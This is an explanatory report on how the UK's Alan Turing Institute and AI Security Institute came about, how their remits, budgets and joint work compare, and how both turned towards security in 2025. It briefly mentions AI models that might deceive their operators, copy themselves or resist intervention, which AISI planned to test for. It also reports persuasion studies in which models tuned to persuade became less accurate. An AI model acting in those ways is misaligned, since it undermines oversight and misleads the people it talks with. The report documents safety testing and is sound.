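# The Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute: remits, joint work and the question of who leads

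## Why the government built a taskforce when it already had a national AI institute, 2015 to October 2023

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It is a charity based at the British Library in London and depends largely on public money. Its core grant comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The AI Security Institute (AISI) is newer and is part of the government. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both bodies employ AI researchers, advise ministers and work with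 the intelligence agencies, so people often confuse them.

### A charity and a team in a ministry

A board of trustees governs the Turing, chooses its chief executive and approves its strategy. Charity law binds the trustees to the institute's public purposes, whatever the government wants. Ministers can press them through funding, but only indirectly, because EPSRC awards the grant. Under the Haldane principle, an old convention of British science funding, researchers, not ministers, choose the projects. Outside experts review the whole institute every five years. Nick Jennings chaired the panel for EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), which is dated September 2023 and was published with written responses from the institute and its funder.

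The Taskforce was legally part of DSIT. Ministers chose its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and could change its priorities without needing trustees' agreement. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in its hearing *Large language models* (2023), that the prime minister had instructed him, "You report to me and the Secretary of State for DSIT."

The taskforce and the Turing differed less in their access to secret material than their legal forms suggest. Hogarth's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. *Turing 2.0*, the strategy the Alan Turing Institute published early in 2023, lists the Ministry of Defence, its laboratory Dstl, GCHQ and the security service MI5 among the institute's strategic partners. A charity can therefore do secret work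 when an agency brings it in, but a team of officials starts closer to the agencies and can take a finding straight to the minister who has to act on it.

The Taskforce studied frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day (official papers also use "advanced AI"). In 2023 these were chiefly large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which learn from enormous quantities of text. An evaluation is a systematic test of what such a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions. In others, specialists try to draw out unsafe behaviour, or train the model further to find out how far a skilled attacker could extend its abilities. Evaluations do not give a model a licence or a pass mark, and the Taskforce had no power to stop a company releasing one.

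### What the Turing was built to do

Ministers founded the Turing for data science, not to study frontier AI. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, recommended a national centre for data science in 2013. The government announced one in 2014 and promised it £42 million. ITPro's *Big data investments* called the funding a step forward for British computing research. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) set up the institute in 2015 as a joint venture with EPSRC, and each partner contributed a five-year grant. The Turing added artificial intelligence to its remit only in 2017, after a government-commissioned review by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti recommended it.

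Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist involved in the joint venture from 2014, recalls in *Ten Years of Turing* (2025) that its design forced rival universities to cooperate, but the sums on offer were too small to control how they behaved, so the incentives were mostly reputational. The institute also had no assured long-term funding. By 2023 it had grown into a network of 38 universities and more than 500 researchers. Such a network is good at finding the right statistician for a hospital or an air traffic controller. But the Turing was not designed to build or test frontier models, which requires a concentrated engineering team with a great deal of computing power.

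The institute's leaders nevertheless claimed a very broad role. *Turing 2.0* described the remit as "one of national leadership" and offered the government independent, trusted advice. It said no other UK organisation could take the institute's place as a world-leading authority with a national remit. Within weeks or months, the government announced the taskforce.

### From "build and adopt" to testing

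On 24 April 2023, the government promised an initial £100 million for an expert taskforce. According to the press release's title, the money would help the UK "Build and Adopt Next Generation of Safe AI". The AI Now Institute cites the release as an example of governments invoking "sovereign capabilities" in language models, meaning the ability to build or run them without depending on foreign suppliers. This first public description of the Taskforce emphasised having and using foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. The Turing published a response to the announcement.

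The Taskforce had several aims from early on. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) lists three core parts of its mission: safety research and evaluation, finding new uses for AI in public services, and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Hogarth became chair in June and by September was telling peers that the security risks came first and the opportunities would follow, which he called "a sequencing challenge". Asked about the lack of ethicists on the advisory board, and whether a team of AI researchers alone could design safeguards, he pointed to the national security experts and to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor on the board, and asked for patience.

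Hiring was the hard part. Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher working full time in the department, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce had ten such researchers with 50 years of experience between them, though it was competing with private employers who offered ten times the pay. By the end of October the team's combined experience had reached 150 years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the team's second progress report, which Hogarth wrote in the style of a start-up's letter to investors. These totals show how fast the team grew but don't measure the quality of its tests.

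In June 2023 several large AI companies also promised to give the government, through the Taskforce, early and deeper access to their models, and this promise mattered more than the new team's budget. Outside researchers could already question public chatbots, but access before release would let officials look for dangerous abilities while the company still had time to act. The commitment was voluntary, and at the end of October Hogarth still described the Taskforce as working with the companies to secure that access.

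### The charge that the Turing had missed modern AI

Several people criticised the Turing that same spring and summer. The bluntest was Martin Goodson, chief executive of Evolution AI and a member of the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI committee. In a post for the society's data science and AI section, he argued that the Turing had failed to develop modern AI in the UK. Alex Chalmers's essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes his description of the institute as "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

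More damaging criticism followed on 13 June in *A New National Purpose*, a report for Tony Blair and William Hague (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). The report argued that official advisers had not noticed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, or its use in those models "until ChatGPT was headline news". It added that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, the University of Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of language models or artificial general intelligence. It recommended that ministers wind down the Turing's AI functions and give the money to a new public laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. The Turing could keep its work on digital twins, which are computer models of physical things such as bridges or engines.

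Sentinel was to develop ways of inspecting and controlling advanced systems, keep the state's understanding close to the cutting edge, and fund research into kinds of AI that are easier to interpret. It would need a technical leader, freedom over pay and hiring, high information security and substantial funding. Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not want it to advance capabilities for their own sake. Much of this resembles what AISI later became, but they also imagined a physical laboratory that would grow into the "brain" of an international regulator.

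Critics could fairly say that the institute's strategy, *Turing 2.0*, said little about large language models, but not that it said nothing. One sentence in its introduction mentions GPT-3 and ChatGPT and their versatility, from poetry to computer code, and a later passage describes ChatGPT as a glimpse of how AI might complement human work. The institute's three stated goals (research applied to national challenges, skills, and an informed public conversation) do not single these models out. This is thin coverage, given that ChatGPT had been public since November 2022.

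Macon-Cooney and colleagues cite Goodson's post for their wider verdict that the Turing had "demonstrably" not kept Britain at the cutting edge, so the two sources are not fully independent findings against the institute. Their own argument is that EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and Mila, a publicly supported institute in Montreal, had done a lot on fairly low budgets, so lack of money alone could not excuse the Turing. This is reasonable for research papers but less convincing for frontier systems. In the same report, they compare Sentinel's needs with DeepMind's budget of roughly £1 billion a year and warn that a lab too small to be globally relevant is not worth funding at all.

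Anjali Mazumder, who led the Turing's work on AI, justice and human rights, discussed the effects of language models on society in a round table that Real World Data Science (2023) published in May. Goodson was among the other contributors. The institute had also written guidance with the Information Commissioner on explaining decisions made with AI. This work on the technology's consequences is evidence against the description "irrelevant" if relevance includes governing AI, but it does not rebut Goodson's narrower complaint about developing it.

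### The replies

Adrian Smith, the Turing's departing director, called the Blair report's comments on the institute "ill-informed" and said the report had not drawn on a wide enough range of opinion. Times Higher Education reported that he pointed to the institute's partnerships with industry and the public sector, described it as uniquely placed to advise ministers, and asked for significant new investment. Smith was defending a different role from the one the critics had in mind, and he did not explain why national advisers had been slow to anticipate language models.

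Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive, took a similar position in September, sitting beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing. "I do not accept the criticisms," Innes said, citing the work for MI5 and a project with the air traffic control service. But Innes also welcomed the Taskforce's ambition and agreed that, with most cutting-edge work now done in industrial laboratories, "we cannot do what we have always done".

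Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had served on the AI Council, the government's panel of outside advisers, made the sharpest objection to the new arrangement. After seven years of working with government, he was "a little annoyed" to hear that the state lacked expertise. He noted that £100 million was small beside UKRI's budget of around £7 billion a year, and that ministers and the press had paid little attention to existing investments, including those linked to the Turing. Drawing on management theory, he also told the Communications and Digital Committee that a central expert group absorbs new technology quickly but then struggles to spread what it knows through the rest of the organisation. The Taskforce was such a group, so this was a real drawback of the design, though perhaps one worth accepting given that the department had started with a single specialist.

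Wendy Hall's phrase "tech bro takeover", often applied to this quarrel, comes from an October 2024 speech that criticised the government rather than the Turing. UKTN's *AI policymaking captured by ‘tech bro takeover’* (2024) reported Hall's complaint that the government had closed the AI Council, where 9 of the 19 members were women, and that men had since taken almost all the senior posts in AI policy. Hall also objected that the government had invited few academics to its AI safety summit in November 2023. The UK Parliament record of another Lords session shows that Hall had a stake in the older system, having co-chaired the 2017 review and then served on the council. That stake does not affect the figures about the council. The broader claim, that ministers had decided to do without academics, fits the Taskforce less well, since its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher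 and a pioneer of the field.

### What ministers said, and what others inferred

In April the taskforce's stated purpose was to build and adopt safe AI, with sovereign capability as a theme. By September Hogarth described its core objective as "state capacity". Private companies now led the field and tested their own products, and he wanted officials who could check the results rather than leave the companies "marking their own homework". Assessing some of the risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, required experts on the models and experts on the threats to work in the same team. A summit seven weeks away added time pressure.

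The claim that the government built the Taskforce because the Turing had failed is an inference. Hogarth did not give this reason when peers asked what the Taskforce was for. The Blair report cannot have prompted the decision, since it appeared seven weeks after the announcement and praised the existing Taskforce. It may have influenced the reporting line, because it recommended that the chair answer directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth answered jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. Lawrence's explanation for the neglect of existing bodies was that a new department was still getting established.

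Low confidence in the Turing may well have played some part, and there were grounds for it. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the independent panel of the five-yearly review found clear value in the institute's work but judged that its governance hindered its national role. But that judgement came too late to explain a decision of April 2023. Ministers who wanted direct control, quick hiring and confidential access to companies' models would have had reason to keep the work in-house even if the Turing had been strong in language models. The Turing's critics were not alone in wanting more testing. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) called for another body, a Centre for AI Evaluation, in September, when the Taskforce was already at work.

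None of this explains why the Taskforce did not at least take on the Turing as a partner. By 30 October it had announced 11 partner organisations: ARC Evals, Advai, the Centre for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research, Trail of Bits, Apollo Research and OpenMined. The list included neither the Turing nor any university, although the University of Bristol was preparing to host a supercomputer that the Taskforce would use. The partners were mostly specialist companies and non-profit groups, many of them American, with skills in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. The list is decent evidence that Hogarth's team did not regard the national institute as a main supplier of frontier testing, but it does little to show a deliberate snub and does not rule out informal contact. Days later, when the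 government confirmed that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, it said the new body would look to work closely with the Turing.

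## The AI Safety Institute beside the Turing from November 2023: remits, money and joint work

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became AISI's first staff. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented its remit to Parliament in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

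### What AISI was for

The government gave AISI the functions of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational research on AI safety, and improving the exchange of information about risks. Evaluation was a young science in 2023 and testers could easily underestimate a system's abilities, so part of the research would go into designing better tests and working out what their results could prove. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government about their systems, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell each other, so AISI might act as a trusted go-between.

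The early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a weapon or run a large disinformation campaign;
- societal impacts, including manipulation, bias, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions;
- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold against people determined to break them;
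- loss of control, such as whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

Like the Taskforce, AISI had no regulatory power. Ministers expected its tests to inform decisions by governments and companies and to give early warning of the worst risks. But the AI companies had promised access to their models to the Taskforce, not AISI, and the government could say only that it would ask them to extend that access to AISI.

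Donelan's department gave two main reasons for doing this work within government. The first was that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. The second was that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. The first reason supports independent testing, which a charity could also provide. The second is a stronger case for AISI, though the Turing already did secret work and could also take part.

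The government also promised that AISI would work with existing organisations to avoid duplication and would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not take on. The Taskforce's two other aims, public-sector uses of AI and national capability, stayed in DSIT as policy functions rather than moving to AISI. These aims were the closest to the Turing's everyday work, so AISI's initial remit overlapped less with that work than the Taskforce's stated aims had.

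### What the Turing was doing at the same time

The Turing's 2023 strategy organised its research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health care. Frontier AI safety was not one of them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes an organisation that mostly applied AI to other organisations' problems. Its researchers worked with the Met Office to build FastNet, a weather model about as accurate as the Met Office's existing global model at forecasting temperature, humidity and pressure. In summer 2023 the Turing's air traffic project ran trials in which controllers and AI agents worked side by side on historical traffic. Another team built a prototype planning tool with DSIT's Geospatial Commission and tried it in Newcastle.

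The table compares AISI's plans and early work with the Turing's work in 2023 and 2024.

| Area | AISI | The Turing |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Tests of help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons | Defence research on hostile uses of AI, such as deepfakes |
| Societal impacts | Tests for persuasion, bias and effects on democracy | Ethics guidance, public surveys, research on policing and disinformation |
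| System safety and security | Attacks on the safeguards of frontier models | Guides to attacking and defending AI systems, and new defensive methods |
| Loss of control | Tests for deception and self-replication | No programme in its annual report |
| Public services, skills and standards | Outside its core functions | A large part of its work |
| Access to unreleased frontier models | Yes, by voluntary agreement with companies | None in its annual report |

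The two bodies did different work on AI security. The Turing's Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre opened in January 2023 with funding from the defence laboratory Dstl. With MITRE, an American non-profit research corporation, it published two playbooks on "red teaming" (simulating attacks on an AI system to find its weak points) and "blue teaming" (protecting the system without reducing its performance). Many kinds of organisation could apply these methods to their own systems. AISI planned to attack the safeguards of the newest general-purpose models, sometimes before their public release.

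The overlap was larger on societal impacts. The Turing had written guidance on AI ethics for the public sector, and in 2022 it and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, surveyed 4,000 people about 17 uses of AI. The Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) ran an exercise to see how senior national security officials would respond to intelligence reports based on AI. These projects studied institutions and the public, while AISI intended to measure the models' effects on people, but each body would have found the other's results useful.

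Access to unreleased models separated the two most clearly. In February 2024, Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024) announced that AISI had begun testing advanced systems for harmful capabilities before their release. AISI had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. That April it signed an agreement with its American counterpart, and the two governments later ran several joint tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute. AISI also had priority use of the government's new supercomputers, including the one at Bristol. The Turing wanted to make language models more efficient and reliable, but the annual report describes no plan to test other developers' models for dangerous abilities.

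### The money

The two budgets are easy to confuse because both involve £100 million. AISI's £100 million was the initial investment in the Taskforce. In November 2023 the UK government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money. The founding paper did not give the annual amount.

The Turing's core grant, awarded in April 2024, was £100 million over five years, an average of £20 million a year. Some reports wrongly present the full £100 million as an annual grant. The award was an improvement on the Turing's recent one-year core grants, which had made it risky to start long programmes, and it exceeded the minimum of £15 million a year that the panel for its five-year review had recommended.

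As a rough comparison, if the Taskforce's £100 million had covered exactly two years, AISI would have had £50 million a year, two and a half times the Turing's new core grant. However, the core grant was less than half of the Turing's income, which totalled £45 million in the year to March 2024. Research councils provided £20.4 million, research partners £11.4 million, and the subsidiary that holds the Turing's commercial defence and security partnership £10.3 million. The Turing spent £53 million that year, running a deficit of £7.9 million as it used money received in earlier years.

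So the Turing was not small compared with AISI, and the two differed more in how freely they could use their money. AISI could spend most of its money on one problem. The Turing spent a quarter of its money on grants to partner institutions, and much of its income was tied to particular projects, of which it had run several hundred in five years.

### A promise to work closely together

The UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that AISI would "look to work closely with" the Turing, which committed neither side to anything specific. The government also announced two partnerships already agreed, with the United States' AI safety institute and the government of Singapore, but no such agreement with the Turing. Jean Innes, the Turing's chief executive, welcomed AISI and looked forward to "collaborating in the weeks and months ahead". Innes offered the Turing's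 expertise alongside that of the universities and pointed to the country's record on AI safety, ethics and standards.

The Turing appeared only once in the founding paper, published the same day. In a box about societal impacts, it was listed as one of several bodies and programmes whose existing work AISI's evaluations would build on, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit within government. The Turing was not named in the passages on partnerships, research or national security, although it had defence and intelligence partners.

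The Turing's five-year review shows how unsettled the relation was. EPSRC's panel finished it in December 2023, less than two months after AISI's launch. The panel thought that a national institute for AI should bring together the country's best experts, be independent of vested interests, represent the UK abroad, and have a clearly defined role in relation to government. It found a good deal of confusion about the Turing's role in relation to government. Some departments trusted the Turing's advice, but representatives of other government bodies told the panel that the Turing could not always respond as quickly as they needed. Opinions also differed on whether any single body could be the definitive adviser on all of AI, and the panel said it had no authority to give the Turing that job. Advising on a large scale would require a mandate from higher up and significant extra funds.

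The panel named AISI, DSIT and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies with which the Turing had no "mutually agreed consensus" about how they related to each other. It wanted a clear statement of who did what, to prevent duplication and make the field easier to navigate, and it asked EPSRC, DSIT and the Turing to define the national role together by March 2024. It held the Turing only partly responsible, since it thought that funders and the government also had to help resolve the matter. The panel had some direct knowledge of AISI's side, having interviewed Yarin Gal of the Taskforce. Its finding is good evidence that ministers had launched a second institute without settling its relation to the first. AISI was only weeks old at the time, so the finding is not evidence of how the two institutes worked together afterwards.

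### What the two have done together

The public record of joint work up to December 2026 is thin. The closest thing to a formal partnership was a grants programme that Donelan announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. It offered up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns the effects of AI on society and its institutions. Computer Weekly reported that the government intended the grants to broaden AISI's remit into this area. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, AISI would deliver the programme in partnership with UKRI and the Turing. Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher, would lead it from inside AISI. Helen Margetts supported the scheme on the Turing's behalf, as Carter reported in *UK putting £8.5m into research that helps protect society from AI risks*.

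When applications opened in October, the named partners had changed. The UK AI Safety Institute's official call for proposals, *Systemic Safety Grants*, listed EPSRC and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gave the same two partners, with £4 million available at first and up to £200,000 for each of about 20 projects. The UK AI Security Institute lists Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Turing as leaders of one of the funded projects, on AI-enabled disinformation. The Turing's role may have changed because an organisation that helps to run a competition cannot comfortably enter it, but this is a guess. The award is the clearest example of AISI paying for work at the Turing, though it was at most a small sum for either organisation.

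Both institutes also belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private programme on AI and national security. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists ten partner organisations, including the Turing, AISI, GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Oxford. The government put in more than £8 million.

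The Turing's role in the laboratory is much clearer than AISI's. Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, named the Turing as one of four delivery partners, with Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Turing does its own research and runs programmes with universities in the UK and close allied countries. The same page groups the public bodies together as "HM Government" and does not describe AISI's contribution. The available evidence therefore shows that both institutes belong to the programme, but not that their staff worked on a project together.

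The laboratory also added to the duplication that the government had promised to avoid. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a report on the trade site Telecoms.com, said that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. AISI's founding paper had put both safety and security within its scope, defining security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption. But the laboratory was also meant to help companies bring security products to market, which was not among AISI's three functions.

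Two large studies of AI persuasion have a looser connection. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

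AISI researchers led much of this work, and Margetts, who was the Turing's director of public policy at the time of the five-year review, is an author of both papers. Both papers give Margetts's affiliation as the University of Oxford only, and neither lists the Turing as any author's institution. The studies are therefore collaborations between AISI and several universities, with a personal link to the Turing through Margetts, rather than joint work between the two institutes.

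AISI and the Turing also had a smaller contact, through consultation rather than joint research, on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the review of evidence that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. AISI hosted the report's secretariat, which thanked the Turing and four other British organisations, including AISI, for support and comments.

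The Turing's account of its research, partnerships and policy work in 2023–24 includes no project done with or for AISI, although CETaS studies technology and national security and takes commissions from the state. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, for example, commissioned its study of AI in national security decisions. AISI announced two research directors in February 2024, both from outside the Turing. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, who took charge of the work on societal impacts, came from Oxford. Less senior researchers may have moved between the institutes without either announcing it.

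In May and June 2026 AISI announced closer work with Australia's AI safety institute and a joint statement with Germany. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, has raised more than £27 million from backers that include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian institutes. AISI says the first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. By then AISI was bringing researchers together and distributing money internationally, as the review panel had expected a national institute like the Turing to do.

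Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* when preparing to leave that some of its work is good because AISI is within the government and some because it is "an independent research org full of talented people". Calling AISI independent is partly fair, because it is free to choose many of its research questions. But it remains part of DSIT and lacks the independent board that EPSRC's panel considered essential for a national institute.

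## Both institutes are turned towards security, 2025

The Labour government elected in July 2024 redirected both institutes towards security during 2025. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, could instruct AISI because it was part of his department. The Turing's trustees could refuse him, but their institute needed public money.

### The January plan

Soon after the election, Kyle asked the technology investor Matt Clifford how Britain could make more of AI. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, Clifford advised ministers to "continue to support and grow" AISI. He credited it with being the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release. He wanted any new regulation to preserve the trust it had built, and a larger budget for its systemic safety grants.

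Clifford was much less enthusiastic about the Turing. He advised ministers to "consider the broader institutional landscape and the full potential" of the institute to advance cutting-edge work, support the government's missions and attract talent from abroad. When he discussed recruiting elite researchers, he named AISI as a possible employer but not the Turing. In *How not to build an AI Institute*, Alex Chalmers interpreted the recommendation as a veiled way of saying that the Turing was not fulfilling its purpose. That is plausible given how warmly Clifford wrote about AISI, though the wording is also consistent with giving the Turing a larger role.

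The UK government agreed to both recommendations on the day of publication. It said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, which would give the institute a legal basis that a team in a ministry lacks. AISI still describes itself as a directorate of the department. For the Turing, the government promised only to work with the institute and UKRI and to give an update in the autumn.

### AISI gets a new name

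Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave the details. AISI gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, including on the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the defence laboratory Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI, and with LASR and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

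Kyle nevertheless said that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. AISI had always prioritised weapons and cyberattacks, but the UK government had originally also included bias in the institute's remit.

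AISI kept more of its old remit than its new name suggests. It continued its large experiments on political persuasion and remained interested in systems that might escape human control. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He had also instructed AISI to test models from any country, whether or not their developers let anyone download them.

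Dropping bias mattered for AISI's relationship with the Turing, because AISI's founding paper had named the Turing as a source to build on in the area that included bias. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system is safe and does what its maker claims. He did not mention the Turing or its ethics guidance. The first of the year's two redirections therefore removed one of the few official links between the institutes.

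The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported alarm from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection, reading the partnership with Dstl as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. Such models have security weaknesses, and an adversary can extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready, and asked for testing insulated from industry partnerships.

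The announcement gives little support to the first part of this objection, since AISI and Dstl were to assess what the models could do, not put them into service. The point about insulation is stronger, because on the day of the renaming the same department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, while AISI was working with Anthropic to evaluate its models. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, had made the agreement, but both teams answered to Kyle.

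### Kyle's letter to the Turing

In early July Kyle wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Turing's trustees. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that Kyle wanted defence, national security and sovereign capabilities to come first, and that he suggested the institute overhaul its leadership to match. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that the Turing's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus. Kyle also wanted the institute to concentrate on research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do.

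Kyle wrote that the Turing's existing funding should continue, but that the government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026 and that further investment would depend on the institute carrying out his vision. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reported that, in return, he offered to maintain the government's defence and security research funding at the Turing for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute and supply it with new research problems.

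Defence policy partly explained the timing. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had just committed Britain to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government defence review had called for a rapid shift towards autonomous systems and AI. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, welcomed Kyle's letter and spoke of "an AI arms race". His company supplies software to the armed forces, so it had an interest in the outcome.

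Kyle acknowledged that the Turing was independent but argued that its reliance on public money obliged it to provide value. His formal powers over it were weak. Chalmers explained in UnHerd (2025) that once ministers have approved UKRI's strategy, which ran until 2027, the law stops them interfering in funding decisions. Kyle had instructed AISI on which models to test, but he could only make the Turing a proposal with money attached.

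On 14 August, Chalmers wrote that the Turing's leaders had told staff they had no plans to change its focus and were betting that political interest would fade. They gave way the next day. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) quoted the reply from Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes. They called it "our duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country, and promised closer ties with the defence and security agencies at executive and board level. The Stack reported that they had also set up a senior working group of officials and Turing staff.

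Innes and Gurr said they would still continue work on the environment and health care where it served the government's missions and the interests of philanthropic and private funders. Innes announced her departure on 4 September, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a cabinet reshuffle soon afterwards. The minister Lord Vallance confirmed in *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a written answer of 18 September, that the policy remained in place.

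At the end of October the Turing published its new programme, described in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (Horton, 2025). In defence, its researchers would build AI tools to protect energy, transport and other essential infrastructure from cyberattack. They would also work on AI security, protective sensing and the assessment of strategic threats. The environmental work included faster forecasts of weather, oceans and sea ice, and the health work centred on computer models of individual patients' hearts. Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, was to advise the board on defence by November.

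The Turing used Kyle's language to describe its environmental forecasting, calling it a "sovereign capability", though the work had little to do with defence. It had meanwhile closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. Most of these cuts were planned before Kyle wrote his letter, although Computer Weekly linked them to it. In April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said that the institute would carry forward only 22 of 104 projects.

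### How far the work was "complementary"

The letter prompted an MP to ask the department on 7 July how the two remits now differed. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied three days later in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). She wrote that AISI gave governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developed ways to reduce them. The Turing, she wrote, did research, helped train people and informed public debate, and Kyle had proposed to shift its remit towards security. Clark called their work "complementary" because together they would let the country exploit the benefits of AI while mitigating the risks.

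This describes the Turing before the letter better than the one Kyle was asking for. When the Turing forecasts the weather and AISI tests whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent, the Turing is clearly pursuing AI's benefits and AISI is studying its risks. Once both work on security, the finer distinction is that the Turing uses AI to protect the country while AISI works to protect it from AI. That still separates a good deal of their work. Building sensors that use AI to detect intruders doesn't require much knowledge of frontier models, and tests for deceptive behaviour in those models are of little use to a military planner looking for a better sensor.

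The two institutes' remits overlap in cyber defence. To build an AI system that protects an electricity network, engineers have to test it against realistic attacks, and attackers increasingly have capable models of their own. The engineers therefore need to know what current models can do and how soon ordinary criminals will have them, which AISI measures. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. That gap is a rough estimate of how much warning someone defending a power station will have. The Turing's defensive work would in turn raise the dual-use questions that AISI was set up to study, since a tool that finds weaknesses for engineers to repair could help an intruder find the same weaknesses.

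AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems from attack, is another subject the institutes share. The Turing included it in its October programme, and it had been within AISI's scope since 2023. Assurance is almost a shared subject. *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a CETaS study done with Imperial College London, examined what held back the supply of assurance services and the demand for them. AISI also checks AI systems, but it concentrates on the most capable general models, whereas a defence buyer may need to check a much narrower product.

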